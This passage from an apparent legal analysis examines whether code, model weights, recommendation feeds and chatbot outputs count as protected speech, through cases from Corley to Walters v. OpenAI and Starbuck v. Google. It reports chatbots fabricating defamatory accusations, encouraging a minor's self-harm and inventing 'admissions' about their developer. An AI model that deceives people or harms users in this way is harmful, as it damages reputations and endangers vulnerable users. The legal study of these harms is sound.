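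The court then rejected Corley's argument that the Act singled out scientific expression on one topic, ways of getting round DVD encryption. It reasoned that DeCSS had a functional part as well as an expressive one, because a computer can run a program at the click of a mouse, whereas a recipe produces nothing until a cook understands it and acts on it. The Act applied to DeCSS only because of its function, and would have applied equally to a version that no human could understand. The court compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would still be a rule about keys even if some had slogans engraved on them.

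The answers to these two questions determine how closely a court examines the law, known as the level of scrutiny.

| What the court finds | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not affect expression | Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| The law affects expression but is aimed at function | Intermediate | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary |
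| The law is aimed at the message | Strict | A compelling interest, pursued by the least restrictive means |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and nearly always survive rational-basis review, so evidence matters most under intermediate scrutiny. As Martin explained in Junger's case, the government must show that the harm is real, not conjectural, and that the rule will directly and materially reduce it. The rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive one available, and Corley lost on this point. Congress could have punished only the people who copied films, but the court accepted that a program posted online spreads worldwide at once, and Corley had not proposed a narrower way to stop that. The court upheld an order against posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that offered it, although the program was already widely available.

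Expression and function are harder to separate in code than the skeleton-key comparison suggests. A slogan on a key can exist without the key, but the DeCSS code that carries out the technique is also the most exact explanation of it. Banning the tool therefore removes the best explanation too. The court recognised this loss but considered it justified.

A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the same court had considered software whose instructions went to a person. The program, Recurrence, gave customers signals to buy and sell Swiss franc and Japanese yen futures. Its sellers had not registered as trading advisers, as federal law required, and they argued that compulsory registration restricted their speech. But they had advertised Recurrence as an automatic system with "NOTHING to interpret" and told customers to follow its signals without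 second-guessing them. The court held that Recurrence, sold in this way, was not protected speech. The customer only carried out the program's signals, so the result would have been the same if the program had placed the orders itself.

The ruling depended on how the company sold the program. The court accepted that some customers probably used Recurrence as a source of advice, and that the signals they received might well be protected. It told the trial judge to narrow an order against the company to cover only automatic trading systems. It also warned against extending the ruling carelessly, because doctors, officers and restaurant customers all give instructions that they expect others to follow. The warning matters for the home-repair subscriber from the first section. A chatbot's advice about a ceiling light is also an instruction, but he normally reads and considers it before deciding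 what to do, whereas Recurrence's ideal customer would follow its signals without deliberating.

### The Third Circuit and the printable gun

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, made it harder for free-speech claims about code to reach intermediate scrutiny. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state except a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech.

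Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), holds that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. A court has to look at the facts:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
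- what purpose it serves
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. She also denied that something is speech just because people can learn from it. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that the best way to teach someone how to rob a bank is to rob one. She thought aeronautical charts were a better comparison. They convey information, but courts have treated them more like a compass than a book.

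The company lost because its complaint did not explain which files a printer could use or what they expressed. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing details, but it declined. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* points out that the court therefore did not decide that all gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

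That reading is too generous to the companies. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a publisher of source code can make the government justify its rule without first proving anything about that particular code. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must give specific facts about expression; otherwise, the government does not have to meet intermediate scrutiny.

The company asked the Supreme Court to resolve the difference. It filed its petition in August, and New Jersey at first chose not to reply, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). In September the Court requested a response, which the state filed on November 25. By the start of December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

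### Applying the test to weights

Weights do not fit this case law well, because no one can read them the way a programmer reads source code. They also need a separate program to load them and carry out the calculations. In this respect they resemble printable-gun files. Defense Distributed described its design files as stores of information that do not run by themselves, and Krause acknowledged that such files may not fit the division between source code and object code.

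The best argument that publishing weights is speech is that researchers release them so that others can check their results, look for hidden flaws and study how the model represents ideas. Fletcher found cryptographers doing something similar with source code. A paper cannot replace the weights because it could not convey billions of values in a form that another laboratory could test. *Universal v. Corley* supports this argument. The court held that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant to whether it is speech, and it warned that protecting only descriptions of code would hinder discussion among computer scholars.

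The best argument on the other side is that weights carry no message from anyone. The novel in 1s and 0s can be turned back into sentences its author chose, but decoding a file of weights yields only more numbers. Researchers do learn from weights, but biologists also learn from cells, and a cell is not a statement by whoever supplied it. Most people who download a model want to run it. On this view, a file of weights is more like an engine than an article about engines, and Krause used the same comparison for purely functional code.

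Under the Third Circuit's test, whether the First Amendment covers model weights arguably depends on who transfers them and why. A university that releases weights with its data and methods, and invites others to examine them, has a good claim to coverage. A company that copies weights to its own servers abroad so that customers there can use its chatbot has almost no claim, because it isn't communicating with anyone by moving the file.

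In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally repeal it later. The rule therefore never led a court to decide whether the government may stop someone from publishing weights.

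If a later rule also required a licence for publication, the government would argue that a limit based on computing power is unrelated to any message, which would favour intermediate scrutiny. National security is a substantial interest, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. A challenger would reply that the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it, which would be difficult if foreign developers already published models of similar ability. The DeCSS ruling weakens that reply, because the court upheld the ban even though copies were easy to find.

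The challenger would have a stronger argument against the licence itself. As Fletcher explained, even where the government may ban a manner of speaking outright, it may not make speech depend on a permit that officials can refuse at will. A publication rule for weights would be safer with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court, all of which the rules in Bernstein lacked. The rule would be much harder to defend if officials chose which weights to restrict based on the political opinions the model tends to express, because it would then regulate the message and strict scrutiny would apply.

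### Whether weights contain a copy

Two European courts have examined weights more closely than American courts have in speech cases, because copyright law required them to decide what weights contain. They reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photograph agency Getty told the High Court in London that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a downloaded file, could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy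 of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had, because training had changed the weights without storing the pictures in them. In December 2025 Getty got permission to appeal on this issue.

*GEMA v OpenAI*, in the Munich Regional Court, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics almost exactly. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training data and do not store particular texts. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics, because anyone could recover them with a simple request, and that it did not matter that the text existed only as probabilities spread across many numbers. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them, did not cover memorising them.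 The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering next steps.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. A model can memorise a song that appears thousands of times in its training data and keep no recoverable trace of a photograph that appears once. GEMA had lyrics recovered from the model as evidence, while Getty's remaining claim treated the model as an infringing copy regardless of what it could reproduce. The courts disagree mainly on whether information that can be extracted only by running the model counts as a copy.

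The Munich approach would give an American developer some help with a speech claim but create a problem under copyright law. If weights hold recoverable text, the developer can more easily argue that publishing them communicates something. But the text belongs to the songwriter, and if the developer describes its weights as a store of expression, copyright owners can quote that description against it.

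### Publishing code and answering for what it does

None of these cases gives the publisher of code immunity when the code causes harm. Corley could discuss DeCSS but could not distribute it. The company behind Recurrence had to give up $701,534 in profits, partly because its advertisements misrepresented the program's past results. Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not give "absolute protection against tort liability" to manufacturers whose products cause damage because they run on defective code. Her decision did not depend on this remark, and "absolute" allows for partial protection, but the remark follows from the distinction between the message of code and its function.

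How much protection remains depends on what the defendant did. If the home-repair company is sued over the subscriber's electric shock, the argument that weights are speech would help it little, because he was injured by using a working application, not by reading a file. The company would have to argue instead that the chatbot's answer was speech, which raises separate questions.

A researcher who had only posted the weights, without selling or running anything, would be in a stronger position. A damages award against her would penalise publication itself, so a court that regarded the release as expressive would have to apply at least intermediate scrutiny. In the European Union she might not need a constitutional argument, because the new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A US developer that releases weights to attract paying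 customers falls between these cases. Its lawyers would describe the release as a contribution to science, and the subscriber's lawyers would use the marketing plan to show that it had a commercial purpose.

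## Model outputs and recommendation feeds as speech

A model's output looks more like ordinary speech than its weights do, because people can read, hear or see it. But the First Amendment protects people and companies, not software, so a court has to know whose rights are at stake. The company behind the system may claim the output as its own speech. The user who wrote the prompt may say the system is only a tool for expressing their ideas, like a word processor. A reader may rely on the right to receive information, which applies even to someone who wrote none of it.

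The home-repair subscriber both writes the prompt and reads the answer, and each role gives him a different free-speech claim. If he asks the chatbot to draft a complaint to his landlord and then signs it, the letter is his speech. If he asks how to replace a ceiling light, the answer isn't his speech, since he doesn't know what it will say, but he may still have a right to receive it. The chatbot itself has no claim. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told the Garcia court that it knew of no case in which anyone had claimed rights for an AI system (FIRE, 2025).

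### Search rankings and curated feeds

American courts first considered computed results in disputes over search engines. Google used to give each web page a PageRank, a score of up to 10 based largely on links to it from other pages. Search King, an Oklahoma company, arranged advertising on pages with high scores. When Google cut the score of Search King's own site from 8 to 4, the company sued, alleging that Google had deliberately damaged its business. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the suit in *Search King v. Google* (2003). The judge accepted that a mathematical formula produced the scores, but held that each score was Google's opinion of a page's importance, and that nobody could prove such an opinion false.

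In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China alleged that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, kept their work out of the results it showed in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed their suit too, comparing Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides what to print. The plaintiffs' own allegation hurt their case, because a decision to hide writing about democracy is a political judgement. In both cases the search engine had allegedly acted against particular content on purpose, so neither court had to decide whether a ranking is speech when nobody at the company has a view about the content.

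The US Supreme Court came closer to that question in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had looked only at the best-known feeds and not at everything the laws covered.

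Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained why Texas would probably lose over those feeds. A company that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product has First Amendment protection, even if it excludes only a few items. The Court had already protected a newspaper that refused to print a politician's reply and parade organisers who turned away a group whose message they did not want to convey. Facebook and YouTube keep written standards on the content they disfavour and write algorithms to apply them.

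In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of their own, which left their status open. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, thought the way an algorithm works might matter. If people decide to delete posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about a company that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts those are. *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found similar doubts among four of the nine justices.

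### California's law on feeds for children

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), passed in 2024, has forced courts to address the question in Kagan's footnote. A platform may not show an "addictive feed" to anyone it knows to be a minor unless a parent consents. The Act defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Platforms may still show posts that a minor searches for, or posts by creators the minor has asked to see. From January 2027, they must also check users' ages.

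NetChoice sued first, and on December 31, 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked some parts of the Act but not the restrictions on feeds. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). Judge Nelson, writing for the court, described a spectrum. An algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is probably protected, like a newspaper's front page, while one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". A court needs to know how an algorithm works to place it on the spectrum, so NetChoice could not bring this part of the case on behalf of its members.

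Nelson did rule against another of the Act's provisions, which stopped platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. He held that a like count is speech with a particular content, and that California had less restrictive ways to protect children. Since a computer adds up the likes, the ruling means that a computed result can be speech even if no person chose it, at least when a company presents it to users as a fact.

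Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) gives the Ninth Circuit's ruling as the reason. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (August 2026), Judge Edward Davila refused to block the restrictions on feeds. He had also decided the first case, but this time he had evidence of how each company's system works.

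All three systems first remove or demote posts that break the company's written rules, then rank the rest. Meta's models estimate the probability that a given user will like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and a formula combines these estimates into one score. The table uses invented figures to show how such a formula might work.

| Post | Like | Comment | Watch to end | Score if all count equally | Score if comments count five times |
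|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 30% | 2% | 60% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Argument about a referee | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.70 | 1.50 |

The companies argued that their employees' choices make the ranking expressive. The table partly supports this, because the decision to count each comment five times puts the argument above the cat. They also said the feeds carry a message, which YouTube described as "the user will likely find the displayed content interesting and enriching".

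Davila rejected both arguments. He called the feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. An engineer who decides to favour comments is choosing to encourage a kind of behaviour, not a subject or an opinion. The company says "we think you will find ____ interesting", and the user's data fills in the blank. When YouTube recommends cat videos, its executives are not expressing a belief that cats are good. Davila contrasted this with a ban on hate speech, which he said has a "moral valence" because it expresses the view that hate speech is bad.

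In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised this distinction. He asked why a judgement that a post is bad should be protected when a judgement that it is interesting is not. He also pointed out that the main feeds blend the two, as Kagan had noted in *Moody*. Calvert's first objection is serious. A newspaper's bestseller list ranks books by sales and expresses no opinion of them, yet a law against printing it would restrict speech. The Supreme Court also said in the parade case that speech does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected.

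Davila was more convincing about what the Act regulates. It bars a platform from using a particular child's history to decide what that child sees, which makes the restriction resemble a privacy rule. It does not force a platform to carry any post or stop it from promoting one, so a platform that thinks every teenager should see cat videos may still put them at the top of every teenager's feed. The companies relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing. Davila replied that the drug companies already had a message, their sales pitch, and used the data to make it more persuasive.

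The companies also invoked the rights of their young users. Davila answered that minors could still search for anything they wanted. But a 15-year-old can't search for a musician she has never heard of, and Calvert objected that minors could no longer find lawful content efficiently. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief on this point that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed with two other organisations. The users' claim is in some ways better than the companies' because it doesn't depend on whether the ranking expresses anything. The posts are already speech by other people.

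Davila's order is preliminary, and he wrote that more evidence could change the result. On August 21 he also refused to block the Act during the companies' appeal, because they had not shown that complying would harm them irreparably, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that they asked the Ninth Circuit to block it in September.

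### Whether generated text is anyone's speech

A feed arranges posts that people wrote, while a chatbot composes new sentences, so a chatbot's output looks more like speech but its speaker is harder to identify. In the Garcia case, the judge was not yet prepared to call a chatbot's output speech, and two briefs took opposing positions on the question. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* explains that a University of Colorado law clinic argued, on behalf of three youth organisations, that the output is not speech. After the ruling, FIRE argued that it is speech and urged the court to allow an immediate appeal.

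FIRE began with the developer, arguing that people choose the training material, give the model feedback and fine-tune it to get the kind of output they want. FIRE compared this to the parade organisers' choice of marchers, which shaped the parade's message. It also cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal court in Illinois applied the First Amendment to claims that video games were addictive. Those plaintiffs said the makers could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared requiring such a fix to ordering novelists not to end chapters on cliffhangers.

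The clinic answered that a language model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. Peter Salib, a law professor, developed this view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers build models that can produce almost any text, so no particular sentence is the developer's message. Salib worried about outputs such as instructions for making biological weapons, and wanted lawmakers to be able to restrict them without satisfying strict scrutiny.

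The ceiling-light answer tests FIRE's argument about developers. Suppose the developer had trained its model to mention the circuit breaker before giving any advice about wiring, and the model left it out anyway. The developer's choices explain the chatbot's tone and most of its answers, but this answer is the opposite of what the developer wanted. FIRE could reply that courts protect newspapers even when they make unintended mistakes, but someone at the newspaper wrote the mistaken sentence. The developer's claim is stronger when the chatbot refuses a request because of a rule the developer wrote, such as a ban on praising terrorists, since the model is then carrying out a human decision, as in Barrett's first example.

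FIRE's argument about users works for some outputs and not others. In 2024 a federal court blocked a California law against deceptive AI-generated videos of election candidates, and FIRE took this as a sign that AI output is speech. But a person had made and posted the video at issue, so it was his speech regardless of the tool he used. The argument doesn't work for a chatbot's answer to a question, because a user who asks the question and believes the answer has expressed only the question.

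Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argued that AI output deserves protection even if the company isn't saying anything, because people have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. There is precedent for protecting readers separately in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients and did not need to give the foreign senders any.

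The best examples for treating output as speech are hypothetical laws. FIRE asked whether the government could order every AI system to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about racial integration in the armed forces. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave another example in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), a rule that chatbots may acknowledge only two genders. These cases are difficult for the no-speaker argument because, if output isn't speech, such laws might need only a reasonable link to a legitimate government aim. Supporters of the argument can answer that the reader's interest deserves some weight, but then they have accepted that the Constitution covers output to some extent.

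The best example against protecting chatbot outputs as speech is a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that a minor's constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" would be repugnant to the First Amendment. Relying on the reader's right to receive speech is awkward when the reader is the person who was hurt, because the company would be citing the boy's right against his own mother's claim. In practice, the company cites the rights of its other users. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, reports Character.AI's argument that a court order to make its chatbots less engaging would take speech away from everyone who uses them. He adds that relying on users' rights lets a judge avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

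Critics of the reader's right can also point to a 1976 case about advertising by pharmacists, in which the Supreme Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". If nobody is speaking, there may be nothing to receive. The communist propaganda had authors, even if they were abroad. But the Ninth Circuit protected the like counts in SB 976, which had no author in this sense.

The clinic's other comparison, with copyright, is weaker. US copyright law does not protect works made without a human author, and the clinic argued that the First Amendment should follow the same rule. Requiring a human author makes sense for copyright because it gives the author a monopoly, but free-speech law restrains the government and often covers material that nobody can own. For example, copyright does not protect the list of names and numbers in a telephone directory, but a state could not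 simply ban people from publishing the directory.

A reader's right to receive information and ideas is the soundest basis for protection, because it would stop a government from censoring chatbots without requiring a court to pretend that the developer meant every sentence. It also gives a company less help against a claim for damages, because an award to one injured user mainly pushes the company to take more care, whereas a law that bans an opinion deprives every reader of it. A large enough award can still lead the company to withdraw lawful material.

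### Songs, games and a murder manual

Companies want their output to count as speech partly because courts have rejected a long series of suits over films, songs and games. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne blamed songs that included "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court dismissed the suit, holding that the lyrics were not incitement because Osbourne had not aimed them at causing an immediate suicide and they were not likely to cause one. The court also found that Osbourne and his record company owed the young man no duty of care, because they could not have foreseen his death.

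*Watters v. TSR* (1990) concerned a boy who killed himself after becoming absorbed in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The trial judge ruled against his mother on First Amendment grounds. The Sixth Circuit avoided the constitutional question and reached the same result under Kentucky tort law. The publisher had no reason to know that the boy was vulnerable, and the court would not hold it responsible for his decision to end his life. Lawyers still often list the case as a free-speech victory.

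FIRE cited similar decisions, including a 1979 ruling in favour of television networks sued by a teenager who said he was addicted to violent programmes. In a 1997 case over the killing of a Texas state trooper, the judge worried that holding a record company liable would leave "only the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. Volokh likewise told Bloomberg Government that a jury should not decide whether it was unreasonable to portray teenage suicide romantically in *Romeo and Juliet*.

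These precedents protect chatbots less well than they protect songs. In distinguishing *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the *McCollum* court stressed that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had no live interaction with any particular listener. In *Weirum*, a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first person to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and dismissed its First Amendment defence in a few sentences. A chatbot is more like the disc jockey than a recorded song because it responds live to a particular person, who may have just told it that he is suicidal.

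The best-known decision against a publisher is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry to do it. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting murder.

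The court distinguished between advocating crime in general and giving detailed instructions to someone who means to commit one. To get an early ruling on its free-speech defence, the publisher had made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use the book and had assisted Perry. The court thought a jury could have inferred this intent from the book and its marketing, but suggested that foreseeing misuse would not be enough. The case settled before trial.

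A model can give instructions as detailed as those in *Hit Man* and adapt them to the user's circumstances. But a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions has good evidence that it did not intend to help criminals. *Rice* would be most useful to a plaintiff if a company had removed the refusals and advertised this to people planning crimes.

### Speech outside the First Amendment's protection

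Speech can still fall into a category that the First Amendment does not protect. The law professor Mary Anne Franks made this point to Bloomberg Government, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Most of these categories depend on the speaker's state of mind, so they are hard to apply when a model produced the words.

| Category | What makes the speech unprotected | Application to a chatbot |
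|---|---|---|
| Incitement | The speaker intends imminent lawless action, and the words are likely to cause it | The developer rarely wants the result |
| True threats | The speaker threatens violence and at least recklessly ignores how the words will be taken | The user may be frightened although nobody is threatening him |
| Help with a crime | The speaker intends to assist it | A general-purpose model usually lacks evidence of this intent |
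| Fraud | The speaker knowingly deceives someone for gain | This is easier to prove about a company's advertising than about the model's answers |
| Obscenity | The material is sexual, patently offensive and without serious value | A court judges mainly the content, and the standard is stricter for material given to minors |

The argument that nobody intends a chatbot's output weakens the company's claim to be speaking. But if a court decides that the output is speech anyway, the same argument makes most of these exceptions harder for a plaintiff to use. The plaintiff would then have to look for intent in what the developer knew and did, for example whether it kept a model in use after learning that the model encouraged self-harm.

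None of the categories covers the ceiling-light answer, which was merely careless. If a court treated the chatbot as a publisher, the subscriber would face the reasoning that defeated the parents in *McCollum*. His lawyer would have a better chance comparing the chatbot to a professional adviser. A doctor's advice consists of words, but patients can sue over negligent advice because the doctor knows who is asking and expects the patient to rely on the answer. The subscriber paid for answers to his own questions about his own house, which is closer to consulting an electrician than to buying a book.

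## When output counts as the company's own words

A company that persuades a court that its chatbot's output is its own speech also takes on a speaker's responsibilities. It can be liable for defamation, and it can no longer argue that someone else supplied the words. That argument matters in the United States because Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide.

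Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation, and it is called libel when written. A person defamed by a chatbot does not have to show that the chatbot is a product, because defamation law has always dealt with harm done by words.

### The elements of defamation

Suppose the home-repair subscriber asks the chatbot whether to hire a certain electrician. It falsely answers that she lost her licence after her wiring started a fire, and he hires someone else. If she sues, she must first show that the answer was a statement of fact about her, meaning that a reasonable reader would take it as a claim about real events. Google's page scores did not qualify in *Search King* because they were opinions. An answer about a lost licence normally would qualify. The company will reply that no reasonable reader takes the chatbot's answers as fact, because it warns users about mistakes.

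The next element, publication, requires only that the statement reached someone other than the plaintiff, so one subscriber is enough. This is hard to prove because a chatbot generates each answer anew and in private, and the electrician may never learn of the one that concerns her. Asking the chatbot about herself doesn't prove that anyone else received the statement. She needs the company's logs or a user who will testify. Falsity is easier to prove, because the licensing board's records will contradict an invented event.

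The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether she is a public figure. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. She needs clear and convincing evidence of this. The last element is damage, such as lost work or distress, although many states presume damage when the statement accuses someone of a crime or professional misconduct.

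Fault is the hardest element to apply to generated text. When a newspaper prints a false statement, a court can ask what the reporter who wrote it and the editor who approved it knew. Nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does. Yet a plaintiff who has to prove actual malice against an organisation must show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with it. She therefore has to look for fault in what the company did before the answer was generated, such as releasing the model or designing its safeguards, or in how it later responded to complaints.

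### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT described a different case, in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the foundation's money while serving as its treasurer. It also produced the full text of the complaint. No such case existed and Walters had never been treasurer, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025). Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the story was false (Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

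The Georgia court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 and gave no detailed explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

OpenAI won on three elements. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the court's holding that a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position" would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist, Riehl, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, it had warned him about errors, and the version he used had a knowledge cutoff earlier than the lawsuit. Walters conceded that he had suffered no damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

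The ruling on fault, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, matters most for later cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every mistake however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher would take, and he had none. The court also classed him as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying on expert testimony, which Walters did not try to rebut, that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading.

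Walters had argued that because OpenAI kept warning users that its answers might be false, it must have known that it was spreading falsehoods. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is good on whether a warning should excuse the speaker, but weaker on actual malice, since a newspaper editor knows that next year's issues will contain errors without knowing that any particular sentence is false.

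Goldman points out that the ruling on warnings would end almost all such suits if other courts applied it broadly. According to a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute, one benefit of the ruling is that it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. But the ruling relied on what Riehl knew, and he was unusually well informed. The home-repair subscriber has no comparable reason to doubt what he reads about the electrician. Goldman is also concerned that a negligence standard based on industry practice favours OpenAI, which largely sets that practice.

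### Starbuck v. Google

In December 2023, long before he sued Google, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained on X that Bard, the company's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, and in February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He then sued over 22 outputs dated from August 14 to October 17. They included false statements that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg.

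On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She accepted that Starbuck had alleged enough on publication, actual malice and damage. Google did not argue that the statements were true. It also assumed, for this motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

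Part of Starbuck's case rests on alleged admissions in the output of Google's AI. He alleges that the AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he had called a habitual liar. Adams allowed both allegations because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, a lower bar than the federal "plausible" standard in *Garcia*. The admissions will probably be poor evidence at trial, because a language model does not normally have access to its developer's usage records or motives and may have invented them, as it invented the crimes.

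The letters are much stronger evidence. Adams reasoned that they could prove actual malice if they listed the same false statements and reached the people responsible for the outputs, and those people could have acted but did nothing. Google would then have kept publishing what it knew to be false. Google said that its lawyers were not its engineers, but Adams was not convinced that the legal department was the wrong place to look, since managing an AI tool is a team effort.

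The main factual difference between the two cases is notice. OpenAI had no warning about the Walters story before ChatGPT wrote it, whereas all 22 outputs in the Delaware case came after both letters. The stage of the proceedings matters too. Google relied on *Walters* for its argument about disclaimers, and Adams replied that the Georgia court had evidence of which warnings Riehl received. She had no such evidence about the people who read about Starbuck. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss, so Starbuck's success so far does not show that he will win. He sued Meta over similar statements in 2025 and later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

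Even good evidence of notice may not cover every false claim. Nobody outside the case knows what was in the letters, and Google could not have learned from a letter about invented assault accusations that its model would later invent a shooting. But a letter can give the company a reason to take wider precautions. In 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking a name prevents new false claims as well as old ones, but it also blocks true statements about that person and anyone who shares the name.

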